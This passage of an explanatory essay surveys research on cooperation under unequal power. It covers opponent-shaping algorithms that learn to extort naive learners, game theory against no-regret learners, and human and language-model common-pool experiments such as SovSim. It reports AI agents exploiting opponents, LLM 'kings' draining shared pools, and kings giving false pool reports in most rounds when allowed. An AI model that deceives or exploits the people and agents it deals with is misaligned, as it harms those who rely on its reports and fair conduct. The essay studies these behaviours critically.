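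The formula extends to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version that adds one product of advantages for each of the other agents.

### Rewarding reciprocity directly

Another approach gives an agent a motive to return favours. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, call such agents Reciprocators. A Reciprocator estimates how far each action by the other player raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what that player would do on average. It makes the same estimate for its own effect on the other player, and keeps a running balance:

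new balance = old balance + other player's influence on it − its influence on the other player

It then receives a reward, on top of its game payoff, equal to the old balance times its current influence on the other player.

For example, suppose the worker does a good job and raises the employer's expected return by 2. His balance is now 2. If he pays a bonus that raises her expected return by 1.5, he gets an extra reward of 3 and the balance falls to 0.5. If he withholds the bonus, lowering her expected return by 1.5, he gets −3 instead. If she had slacked and left the balance at −2, withholding the bonus would have given him an extra reward of 3. Subtracting his own influence from the balance stops him from rewarding or punishing her indefinitely for a single act.

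The Reciprocator needs no model of how the other player learns, but in this set-up it sees everyone's actions and rewards. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators steered naive learners towards mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by more elaborate shapers. But in later tournaments, reported in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Reciprocator came first in chicken but last in the Coin Game and in a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by trusting each other to hunt the bigger animal. Lee and colleagues doubted their own reproduction of the method in the Coin Game, so that result is weaker evidence.

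### Shaping an equal and shaping a naive learner

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. In the example with *r* and *w*, the employer has to share less the better he understands the worker's learning. If he looked all the way ahead, he would see that she learns to work every week as long as *r* is at least one half. He would then pay her exactly half the time, earning 4 a week and leaving her with 1.5.

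*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that does look further ahead. It treats each match as one move in a larger game. After each match it chooses a policy for the next one, and it learns which sequence of policies earns the most while the opponent is learning. M-FOS exploited naive learners almost as fully as possible and discovered extortion strategies by itself. When two M-FOS agents were trained against each other, they reached the best joint outcome.

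The table shows how much scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend on which learners are paired. The first three rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the last two from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which introduced SHAPER, a simpler relative of M-FOS. In that paper, too, two naive learners got −2 each.

| First player and second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
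|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| SHAPER and naive | −0.1 | −2.8 |

The naive learner earns more against LOLA than it would under mutual defection, although LOLA takes about 61% of the two agents' combined gain. Against M-FOS and SHAPER, it earns less than it would by defecting in every round. An extortion strategy can't push an opponent who responds sensibly that low, because the opponent can always defect. SHAPER almost reaches the worst outcome for the naive learner, which is to cooperate in every round and get nothing in return.

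Lee and colleagues' experiment helps explain how this can happen. They trained a program, DUOS, to discover its own rule for updating a policy. While playing, DUOS receives only its own payoffs and the moves both players make. It played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Those rates imply average scores per round of about 0.6 for the naive learner and 4.4 for DUOS, so the naive learner again scored less than the 1 it could have had by defecting.

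Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its earlier high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS had changed its policy during the original matches. A naive learner takes small steps towards whatever would score higher against its opponent's current policy, and an opponent that keeps changing policy can apparently keep it moving in the wrong direction.

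This is a clear case of steering that the weaker agent can't check. The naive learner could protect itself at any time by defecting, but its learning rule doesn't represent its opponent as responding to it.

Two copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Much of this difference comes from training. Lee and colleagues spent 40% of the initial training on games between copies, crediting each copy with the pair's average score, and another 40% on games against naive learners. The effect of the training partner is easier to see in M-FOS. The version trained against naive learners came close to last in the prisoner's dilemma when it played itself, while the version trained against another M-FOS agent did slightly better than DUOS.

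Shapers can also do badly together. In chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER kept going straight and DUOS didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. Training only against weaker opponents may not prepare an agent to play against an equal.

### Adapting during a single game

In most of this work, one agent learns slowly while another shapes it over many matches. Modern sequence models, which include language models, can also adapt within a single game. Their parameters stay fixed, but their next action depends on everything that has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning.

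Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from its opponent's moves which kind it was facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

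Removing the fixed strategies from training made the agents defect, and so did telling each agent at the start what kind of opponent it faced. Both changes gave the agents less reason to learn how to work out an opponent's strategy during play.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

- They trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and respond well within a game.
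- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it.
- They trained two such extorters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation.

The ability to adapt makes an agent vulnerable because an opponent can exploit the way it responds. If both agents are vulnerable in this way, their attempts to extort each other can lead to cooperation, but if only one is, the other takes a larger share.

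The last step was less reliable with one of the two training methods. Pairs of extorters trained with that method first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection. The agents were far smaller than commercial language models, so the experiment supports only a cautious prediction about such models.

Some researchers have begun to test language models directly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of its kind, makes one of two learning language-model agents a shaper and reports that such agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts model-free shaping to language models by using structured prompts in ordinary language. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models towards cooperative strategies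 that are hard to exploit. The two papers use closely related techniques for different purposes, but a developer could presumably use either technique for either purpose.

### What a shaper needs

An employer would have difficulty using these methods on a real worker. LOLA and Advantage Alignment would work only if he knew what she wants or could estimate it well. M-FOS doesn't model how the opponent learns, but in the small games it takes both players' policies as input. It also trains by restarting play against the same kind of opponent many times, and an employer can't reset a worker's memory between attempts. Zhou and colleagues consider this kind of training unrealistic when the opponent has conflicting interests.

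DUOS needs much less information while playing, but it learns its rule through long simulated practice. Lee and colleagues used 256,000 simulated lifetimes in the prisoner's dilemma to train a version that played only against copies of itself, and they put the figure for the comparable version of M-FOS at about 2.8 million. Even after training, the contest with the naive learner lasted 1,000 rounds, which would take about 19 years at one round a week.

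Most of the games are also tiny. The prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory has five situations to learn about. The Coin Game has far more, and there the rule DUOS discovered was almost identical to ordinary naive learning and came third out of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the restricted form of the rule they used in that game. Software that deals with thousands of similar customers could get enough practice much faster than an employer with one worker, but nobody has shown that these methods would work in that setting.

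### What a strategist can extract from a learner

Beyond experiments with particular programs, theorists have asked how much any strategist could gain from a learner with a particular guarantee. One such guarantee is no regret, which means that over a long game the learner earns almost as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the moves its opponent actually made.

This guarantee gives some protection against exploitation. In a prisoner's dilemma, always defecting earns at least 1 a round, so a no-regret learner that chooses between the two moves can't keep earning only 0.6 for long. But defecting also beats cooperating against any fixed sequence of opponent's moves. The learner therefore ends up defecting almost all the time, even against tit-for-tat, and misses the gains from cooperating, because it compares its moves as if they had no effect on what the other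 player does.

In other games a strategist can do more. Suppose a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader does better playing Up whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to Up is Left. The only equilibrium is therefore Up and Left, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does best to play Right, and the leader gets 3 and the follower 2, so both gain from the leader's ability to commit.

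But the leader can do better for himself. If he plays Down with probability *d*, the follower expects 1 − *d* from Left and 2*d* from Right, so she is willing to play Right once *d* reaches one third. If she does, he expects 4 − *d*.

| How often the leader plays Down | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (equilibrium) | Left | 2 | 1 |
| One time in three | Right, if she breaks the tie that way | 3.67 | 0.67 |
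| Half the time | Right | 3.5 | 1 |
| Always | Right | 3 | 2 |

When the leader plays Down one third of the time, their joint payoff is 4.33, well above the equilibrium total of 3, but the follower gets only 0.67, less than she gets in equilibrium. She could guarantee herself that much by playing Left two thirds of the time, so the leader can't push her payoff any lower. At one third she is indifferent between Left and Right, but this matters little, because if he plays Down 35% of the time, she strictly prefers Right, and he gets 3.65 while she gets 0.70.

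The leader's Stackelberg value is his best payoff from such a commitment, with ties broken in his favour. He can get it from a learner without announcing anything. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that if he plays the same mixture every round, a learner with low regret will, under mild conditions, come to respond as he wants.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when a strategist can get more than his Stackelberg value. He can't if the no-regret learner has only two actions, like the follower here. If she has more, it depends on how she learns. In some games he can do it against a "mean-based" learner, who favours the action with the highest average payoff so far. Averages over a long history change slowly, so he can build up an action's average and then exploit her while it is still high. The selfish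 trustee used a similar strategy on human volunteers when it made generous repayments and then stopped.

A learner can close this gap by meeting a stricter standard called no swap regret, which also requires that she could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues show that a strategist can get no more than his Stackelberg value from such a learner. In the example, however, that value is 3.67, which leaves her with only 0.67.

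A strategist who doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to find the best commitment by experiment. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games this takes a manageable number of rounds against a learner with no swap regret, but a number that grows exponentially with the number of actions against some mean-based learners. The learners that may be easiest to exploit can therefore also be the hardest to learn about. In an example from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a strategist who faces two no-regret learners instead of one gets less than his Stackelberg value, because the learners' joint behaviour need not settle into the equilibrium he expected.

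### Misleading one's own agent

People increasingly let software bid or trade for them, and this gives them an indirect way to commit. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who each tell a no-regret agent what they want and then leave the agents to play. Each agent pursues the goal it is given but never tries to influence the other agent's learning. A user can sometimes do that by lying to their own agent about what they want, so telling the truth is not always the best choice.

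In the game above, if the leader's agent knows his real payoffs, it learns to play Up and he gets 2. If he instead tells it that his payoff for Down against Left is 5 rather than 1, the reported game has only one equilibrium, in which his agent plays Down a third of the time and the follower's agent plays Left a quarter of the time. The leader's real payoff is then about 3.17, and the follower gets 0.67. The more the leader overstates his payoff for Down against Left, the closer his real payoff gets to 3.67.

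In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, one user can raise his payoff from 2 to nearly 3.5 by lying. The second user then does best to lie as well, and they end up with payoffs of nearly 3 and nearly 4, which is better for both than if neither had lied.

Competition between firms gives the opposite result. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs one half to make. If one firm understates its costs to its agent, the agent produces more, the price falls, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The other firm's profit in the second row follows from Kolumbus and Nisan's formulas.

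| What the firms report | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost, 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| The first reports 3/8, the second 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 (equilibrium) | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If only one firm lies, it gains at the other's expense. When both choose their lies strategically, each earns 28% less than if both had told the truth, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

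## What happens to a shared resource when one member has more power?

If one powerful member of a group overfishes a shared lake, there may be no fish left for anyone, including him, whereas an extorter in a prisoner's dilemma still has an opponent to exploit in the next round. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that communities can manage shared resources well by making their own rules. She and two economists then tested what happens when one member has more power than the others.

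### Bosses and kings

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 participants at two American universities into anonymous groups of four, and each group played one game once. In the common-pool games, each group started with a shared pool of $120. For every $3 a member took out, that member received only $1, and the four members split whatever was left equally. Taking $3 gained the taker 25 cents and cost each of the others 75 cents. The group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everybody took $30.

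There were three versions:

- in groups of equals, all four members decided at the same time and could take up to $30 each;
- in groups with a boss, three "workers" decided first, and the boss saw what they had done before taking up to $30 himself;
- in groups with a king, three "peasants" decided first, taking up to $30 each, and the king could then take everything that was left.

A boss differs from an equal only in moving last, and a king differs from a boss only in having no limit. Groups with a boss earned slightly less than groups of equals, but chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.71). The experiment had only nine groups of equals and eight with a boss, so it could have missed a moderate effect of moving last. Groups with a king earned significantly less than both.

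The averages that Cox and colleagues report imply that each peasant took about $17, and that the king took about $48 of the roughly $70 left. The king then earned about $22 and each peasant about $11, for a group total of about $55. If everyone had taken $30, each would have earned $10. The king received almost four-fifths of the group's gain over that outcome, and the peasants got very little in return for the money they had left in the pool.

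Peasants left less in the pool than equals did (p = 0.02), so some of the damage happened before the king moved. They had reason to be cautious, because how much first movers left had no significant effect on what the last mover did. If all three peasants take $30, only $30 remains and a king can take no more than a boss could, so his extra power matters only if they leave more.

Cox and colleagues also ran public-goods versions with matching payoffs, in which each person started with $10 of their own and the experimenters tripled any contributions. Kings in these games could take what the peasants had contributed, but they took an average of 63 cents, compared with about $18 in the common-pool games. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. A peasant who contributes her own money improves the king's position, whereas one who takes only a little from a full pool still makes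 it worse. If they are right, the damage a king does depends partly on whether he sees the others as giving him something or as taking less than they could have.

In the public-goods games, however, groups with a boss who moved last earned less than groups of equals, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05).

### Repeating the game with language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted the common-pool games for language models in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. They earn a third of what they take plus a quarter of what remains, as in the original. The remainder then doubles, up to 120. If less than 12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

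The simulation has the same three versions as the experiment with people, and a fourth in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants decide. Only he knows its true size, and the peasants know that he may be lying. The agents can't communicate in any other way.

Repetition gives the king a reason to hold back that he lacks in a single round. *Cooperate or Collapse*, the earlier study of agents with equal power, points out that even a purely selfish agent must limit its harvest if it cares about its long-run total. Suppose each peasant takes 15, which leaves 75:

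| King takes | King's payoff | Each peasant's payoff | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 90 |
| 60 | 23.75 | 8.75 | 30 |
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

If all four take 15, each earns 20 and the pool recovers completely, so each could earn 240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes the remaining 75 earns 25 once and then nothing, so he gains 5 in that round and loses 20 in each later one.

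Expecting the peasants to take too much doesn't justify emptying a healthy pool either. Suppose the king expects them to take 30 each in the next round. If he takes 15 now, he earns 20, and he can then earn another 10 by taking the 30 they leave. His total of 30 is more than the 25 he would earn by emptying the pool now. Taking everything is his best choice only in the last round.

The king's position is different if the peasants have already taken 30 each. He can then earn 10 by emptying the pool or 7.5 by leaving it alone, and if he leaves it, the peasants can take everything in the next round. So when a pool collapses under a king, the king isn't necessarily the short-sighted one.

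### Which groups kept their pool?

Borah ran each model five times in each version. The table gives the number of runs that lasted 12 rounds, with the group's average total payoff in brackets.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 (1,052) | 5 (1,083) | 5 (953) | 3 (640) |
| GPT-5 | 5 (925) | 5 (942) | 0 (185) | 0 (178) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 (1,032) | 0 (195) | 0 (42) | 0 (46) |
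| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 (920) | 2 (512) | 0 (62) | 0 (60) |
| o3 | 5 (929) | 2 (704) | 2 (551) | 1 (587) |
| o4-mini | 2 (611) | 0 (312) | 0 (54) | 0 (49) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 (931) | 5 (938) | 3 (784) | 3 (863) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 (901) | 5 (904) | 0 (40) | 0 (40) |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 (920) | 2 (345) | 0 (118) | 0 (40) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 (694) | 5 (988) | 0 (40) | 0 (40) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 (920) | 5 (909) | 5 (916) | 0 (200) |
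| All runs, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Average rounds survived | 11.7 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A group could last all 12 rounds and still empty the pool in the final one. Llama's groups of equals, for example, earned exactly what they would have earned by taking 15 each per round for 11 rounds and then emptying the pool.

Nine of the 11 models succeeded in fewer runs when a king replaced an equal, and none succeeded in more. This is fairly strong evidence that unlimited power was harmful in this simulation. Borah reports much smaller p-values by treating each run as a separate observation, but the main experiments used a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible, and several models gave identical results in all five runs. The 55 runs in each version are therefore closer to 11 observations, and some of the models are related and come from the same company.

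The evidence about bosses is mixed, much as it was for people. Five models did worse with a boss, but the other six kept every run going, and five of those six earned more in total than they did as equals.

A good total can hide an unequal arrangement, as it did with GPT-5. The boss took about 30 in every round, while the workers took about 9 each until the last round. Until then, the group therefore took about 57 per round, just under the 60 that the pool could replace. These figures imply that the boss earned about 293 over the game and each worker about 216, whereas each of four equals earned about 231. The pool survived and the group earned slightly more than the four equals did, but each worker earned less because the boss took more. The workers could not leave, and they could limit what the boss took only by taking more themselves, which would endanger the pool.

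An o3 worker explained that it limited itself to 9 because it expected the boss to take 30 and calculated that the three workers together could take no more than 30 without shrinking the pool. Its cooperation was therefore partly compliance with the boss. The boss in that run also took only 9, to avoid provoking the workers later with a larger share.

### Kings who held back

GPT-4o's groups survived all five runs under a king. In most rounds the king took roughly 15 to 20, but in the last round it took about 75, explaining that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. Borah's annotators classed 90% of a small sample of this king's earlier reasoning as concerned with the common good. That may be accurate, but a selfish king who planned ahead would have acted much the same way, so we can't tell from the king's behaviour alone whether it cared about the group.

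The result also depended a little on how random GPT-4o's answers were. One run in five collapsed under a king at each of the two highest levels of randomness Borah tested.

Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved its pool differently. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round, while its king did so in only one of the 12. Because a king moves last, he can make up for the others' greed by taking less, and he has a reason to if he wants the pool to survive. His power can therefore leave him open to exploitation if the peasants expect him to protect the pool.

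That arrangement ended once the king could lie about the pool, and Gemini went from five surviving runs to none. DeepSeek still survived three times and earned more than it had under an ordinary king. In the six models whose announcements Borah examined, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. This is weak evidence of a general tendency to deceive, because the prompt told the king that his announcement didn't need to be true and asked him to explain his strategy for it.

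Five of those six models typically understated the size of the pool, which would lead trusting peasants to take less. Compared with having an ordinary king, lying had no detectable effect on how long the six models' pools lasted. Its main effect was to make payoffs less equal by giving the king a larger share.

### Why did the pools collapse?

Emptying a healthy pool costs the king money in the long run, so self-interest does not fully explain it. Borah read the reasoning that models wrote before each decision and found three patterns.

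A shared resource can collapse when the more powerful member, the king, considers only the current round. A GPT-4o-mini king found 78 in the pool, calculated that taking 72 would earn it 25.5, and took it. The remaining 6 was too little for the pool to recover. In a separate test, the same model correctly chose a sustainable harvest every time, so it could do the arithmetic but didn't act on it as king.

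The prompts may have encouraged this. As Borah prints them, they define each agent's payoff "this month" and include no instruction to maximise its total payoff over the game. They also leave out the rule that a pool below 12 disappears. Groups of equals received the same incomplete instructions and usually preserved the pool, so the omissions can't be the whole explanation. But they may matter more for an agent that has just read that it can take everything.

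Borah replaced the role names with letters for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results hardly changed, so the word "king" doesn't seem to explain them. It's still unclear whether models respond to the power itself or to the sentence describing it. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models respond to explicit instructions about authority but don't develop the deeper social reasoning found in human hierarchies. Prompts can also combine a role with a personality. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), which pairs a guard with a prisoner, separates the two by using three versions of the guard: abusive, respectful, and with no stated personality. SovSim's prompts give the king no personality.

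In another pattern, the peasants take as much as they can because they expect the king to empty the pool. An o3 peasant reasoned that the king would almost certainly take anything left over, so it should take 30. If that prediction is right, the peasant earns 10 instead of the 5 from taking 15. But if all three peasants act on the same prediction, they leave so little that even a patient king has no reason to preserve what remains.

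GPT-5's results suggest how much this fear can matter. In the first round, its kings took about 26 on average, less than the 30 its bosses took. But its peasants took nearly 16 each, compared with about 9 for its workers, so only about 47 was left and the pool shrank. One plausible reason is that workers can leave enough for a boss because they know he can take no more than 30, whereas peasants can't do this for a king with no limit.

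If so, the king's power did harm before he used it, as republican theorists would expect. Limiting what he can take protects the pool by changing both his behavior and the peasants' expectations.

In the third pattern, agents understand the rule but don't adjust when the pool shrinks. Llama's peasants took 15 each in the first round, and the king took 60 of the remaining 75. The pool recovered only to 30. In the second round, the peasants took 9 each, which seemed moderate to them but left only 3. The pool collapsed even though the king took nothing that round.

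Borah mostly blames the kings and bosses, because pools lasted longer in models where these leaders took a smaller fraction of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). But that fraction also depends on how much the others leave. A king who takes 15 has taken 20% if the peasants left 75, but 50% if they left 30. Greedy peasants can therefore make a king look greedier, so the correlation can't show who caused a collapse.

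Borah's comparison with people also needs correcting. He concludes that GPT-4o's kings came closest to human kings. He says the human kings took $18.16, while GPT-4o's took 17.40 in the first round. But in the original paper, $18.16 is how much the human kings took beyond $30, so they took about $48. It would also be fairer to compare them with GPT-4o's kings in the last round, who took about 75, because the human kings played only one round.

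SovSim is a preprint by a single author that tests only groups of four copies of one model. A group that mixed models might behave differently, since an agent couldn't count on the others to reason as it does. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but they would not necessarily do better. GPT-5 groups collapsed under a king in every run, while groups of the older GPT-4o never did. Neither SovSim nor the human experiment let the group discuss the problem, agree on a rule or punish anyone, the methods Ostrom's communities relied on.

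### Leaders who can't simply take

Besides the right to empty the shared pool, a member can have power over the group's agenda and information. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies leaders who have this power. In the simulation, candidates propose policies for managing a shared resource, and the other agents elect one of them in each cycle. After the harvest, only the leader sees what everyone took and how much remains. The leader then reports to the group, and in some versions the instructions allow it to lie.

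The leader knows much more than the others, but every agent still chooses its own harvest in private. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. A leader who misleads the group faces risks that a SovSim king doesn't, because rivals can challenge the report and voters can choose someone else next time.

Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates different attitudes, from competitive to altruistic, and voters most often chose candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. Some of the benefit of elections may therefore come from picking a cooperative leader, not from being able to remove a bad one. According to Faulkner and colleagues' summary of an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, however, less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping their colony alive, perhaps because they were better at coercing the others into contributing.

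In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave one agent power over the rules. Five agents share a fishery and write laws as short computer programs, which they normally pass by majority vote. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 of the 35 units the group needs each round. Unless the group has saved enough, it must then lose a member or exhaust the lake.

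In the "dictator" condition, where one agent could pass laws without a vote, six of 40 runs lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with one of 40 under majority rule. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Every law expelling a member passed under a dictator, compared with 3.4% under majority rule, which may partly explain any difference. Agents rarely favoured their own removal. One model approved laws it had written 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, and 3% of the time when they would expel the author.

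This dictator had less freedom than a SovSim king because a software check rejected any law that created money from nothing or set catch limits low enough to force members into poverty. But the dictator could still expel members. Under Rehm's measure, a run is a success if nobody starves, even if the group expelled some members. The average number of agents left at the end was almost the same, 0.47 under a dictator and 0.45 under majority rule.

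Savings helped keep groups together more than dictatorship did. When Rehm kept voting in place but gave the group a common treasury of 100 units, all five members survived in ten of the 40 runs.

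## When does cooperation survive unequal power?

The peasants in the common-pool games could do nothing to a king who emptied the pool. In many other relationships, each side can hurt the other, but one can do more harm. A manager can give a careless worker the worst shifts for a month, while the worker can only make the manager's day slightly unpleasant in return.

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) uses cleaner fish as an example of how unequal power could help cooperation. Cleaners pick parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus, and a client that gets bitten often leaves. Two cleaners working on the same client face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because only the one that bites gets the mucus but both lose the client if it leaves. In male-female pairs, the male is larger and chases the female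 when she bites. She never chases him, and she cooperates more the next time they work together. If people behave similarly, punishment should work best when a stronger party punishes a weaker one that doesn't dare to retaliate.

### Unequal power to punish

Bone and colleagues tested how unequal power affects cooperation with 120 people at University College London, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 and the other player lost 2. Either player could sit out a round. After each round, either player could give up 1 to punish the other, who lost 1 if the punisher was a weak player and 4 if the punisher was a strong one. Everyone played one game with a partner of their own type and one with a partner of the other type.

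A defector who takes 3 from a cooperating weak player still has 2 after being punished, more than the 1 that cooperation yields. If the cooperating player is strong, punishment leaves the defector with −1. Therefore, only a strong player can make defecting worse than cooperating in the round where it happens.

| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner | Strong player, strong partner |
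|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Punishes a defector after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Sits out the round | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |

Both strong and weak players cooperated more when their partner was strong. As a result, mixed pairs cooperated in about 77.5% of moves, almost exactly halfway between the rates for two weak players and two strong ones. The estimated overall effect of mixing strong and weak players was close to zero, equivalent to a fall from 77% to about 75%, and could be due to chance.

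An unequal pair of players cooperates more than two weak players but less than two strong ones, so inequality looks harmful only in the second comparison. Cooperation seems to depend on the partner's power to punish, not on the gap in power between the two players.

Fear of punishment explains only some of this. Strong players who had cooperated punished a weak partner's defection 59% of the time, so a weak player who defected against a cooperating strong partner earned an average of 3 − 0.59 × 4 = 0.64 in that round. A strong player who defected against a cooperating weak partner could expect about 2.7, yet strong players in mixed pairs defected as rarely as their partners did.

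Punishment did not measurably increase cooperation. After defecting against a cooperator, weak players switched to cooperation 43% of the time if their partner had not punished them and 35% if their partner had, a difference too small to rely on. Between two strong players, punishment cut the rate from 71% to 22%. The partner's own behaviour had a much clearer effect. Defectors started to cooperate 48% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 10% after their partner had also defected.

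Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, but players retaliated against strong ones in more than a fifth of the cases where they could. The opposite happens among cleaner fish. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may have seen a strong player's punishment as an attempt to get ahead, because it costs the target four times as much as the punisher, whereas a weak player's punishment costs both the same.

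Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, asked whether punishment would work better if people could vary how much they cooperated in response. In this version, another 120 participants chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both players earned 1 for each second they both cooperated, and whoever chose the shorter time got a bonus of 6, which they split if they chose the same time. A strong player's punishment now cost its target 6.

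The pattern was much the same. The median time was 2.5 seconds for weak players with weak partners and 3.9 for strong players with strong partners. In mixed pairs it was 3.3 for weak players and 3.2 for strong ones. Punishment again had no detectable effect on whether people cooperated for longer in the next round. This may be partly because punishing didn't put the punisher ahead. If one player chooses five seconds and the other four, they get 4 and 10 respectively. A strong punisher can reduce this to 3 and 4, so the player who cut the interaction short still gets more than the punisher, but less than the 8 each would have got if both had chosen five seconds.

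Bone and colleagues conclude that a strong partner's threat may promote cooperation even if carrying it out doesn't. If so, some of the weak players' cooperation may be compliance.

The right to sit out limits how far this can go. Bone and colleagues included it to prevent coercion, which they define as forcing a player into a position where she would do better to avoid the other player. Weak players used it most, and in both experiments they used it more after a strong partner had punished them. The cooperation rates exclude rounds that anyone sat out, so weak players may appear more cooperative than they were because they sat out some rounds in which they would otherwise have defected.

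These experiments therefore involved unequal power but little dependence, and so hardly any domination by Lovett's definition. The stakes were also low. A strong player's punishment cost the target 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second, while a female cleaner fish risks serious injury and a worker can lose her income. The results therefore don't show that workers ignore a manager's threats.

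In a pair, you can also stop cooperating with a defector instead of punishing them, and this hurts nobody else. In a group of four, the same response hurts the two members who did nothing wrong, so a fine aimed at one person should be more useful.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied a public goods game with fines of this kind. The members of each group of four first decided how much to contribute, then saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. All four had the same power to punish in two versions, while in four others one member's punishments did more damage than those of the other three.

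They controlled for the members' average power to separate the effect of inequality from the effect of the group having more power overall. Suppose each member of a group of four can punish another by taking 3 units from them for every unit spent. An unequal group with the same average might have one member who can take 6 and three who can take 2. If three members each spend one unit punishing the fourth, the fourth loses 9 units in the equal group. In the unequal group, a weak member would lose 10 but the strong member only 6, so the strong member has less reason to contribute.

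Nikiforakis and colleagues found that unequal groups cooperated as much as equal ones and were just as efficient. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones and punished more, yet earned more. All four members share the public good equally, so the strong members must have earned more mainly because they lost less to punishment.

This is fairly good evidence that unequal enforcement power doesn't have to reduce cooperation in a group, though it does shift the division towards the stronger member. But the players didn't know who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate as people did in Bone's pairs. The result may therefore not apply to workplaces, where staff usually know who cut their hours.

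### Unequal wealth and productivity

Wealth and power often go together, but they aren't the same thing. A rich woman and her poor neighbour may both give to a fund for repairing their road. She can give more, and the repairs may depend on her, but she can't punish the neighbour for keeping his money. An employer, by contrast, has power over a worker because he can take away something the worker needs.

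In experiments on unequal wealth, researchers usually give players different amounts to spend but no way to punish or exclude each other. In 2019, Hauser and colleagues found that pairs in such a game earned the most when one player was both richer and more productive. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated that experiment with students in Beijing and then changed how contributions paid off. More than 1,600 people took part.

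In the first kind of game, returns are linear, so every unit contributed adds the same amount however much others have given. Two players receive 48 units between them each round and decide how much to contribute. The game multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, then splits the total equally. The table shows what happens with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, which have the same average, 1.6, as those in the experiment.

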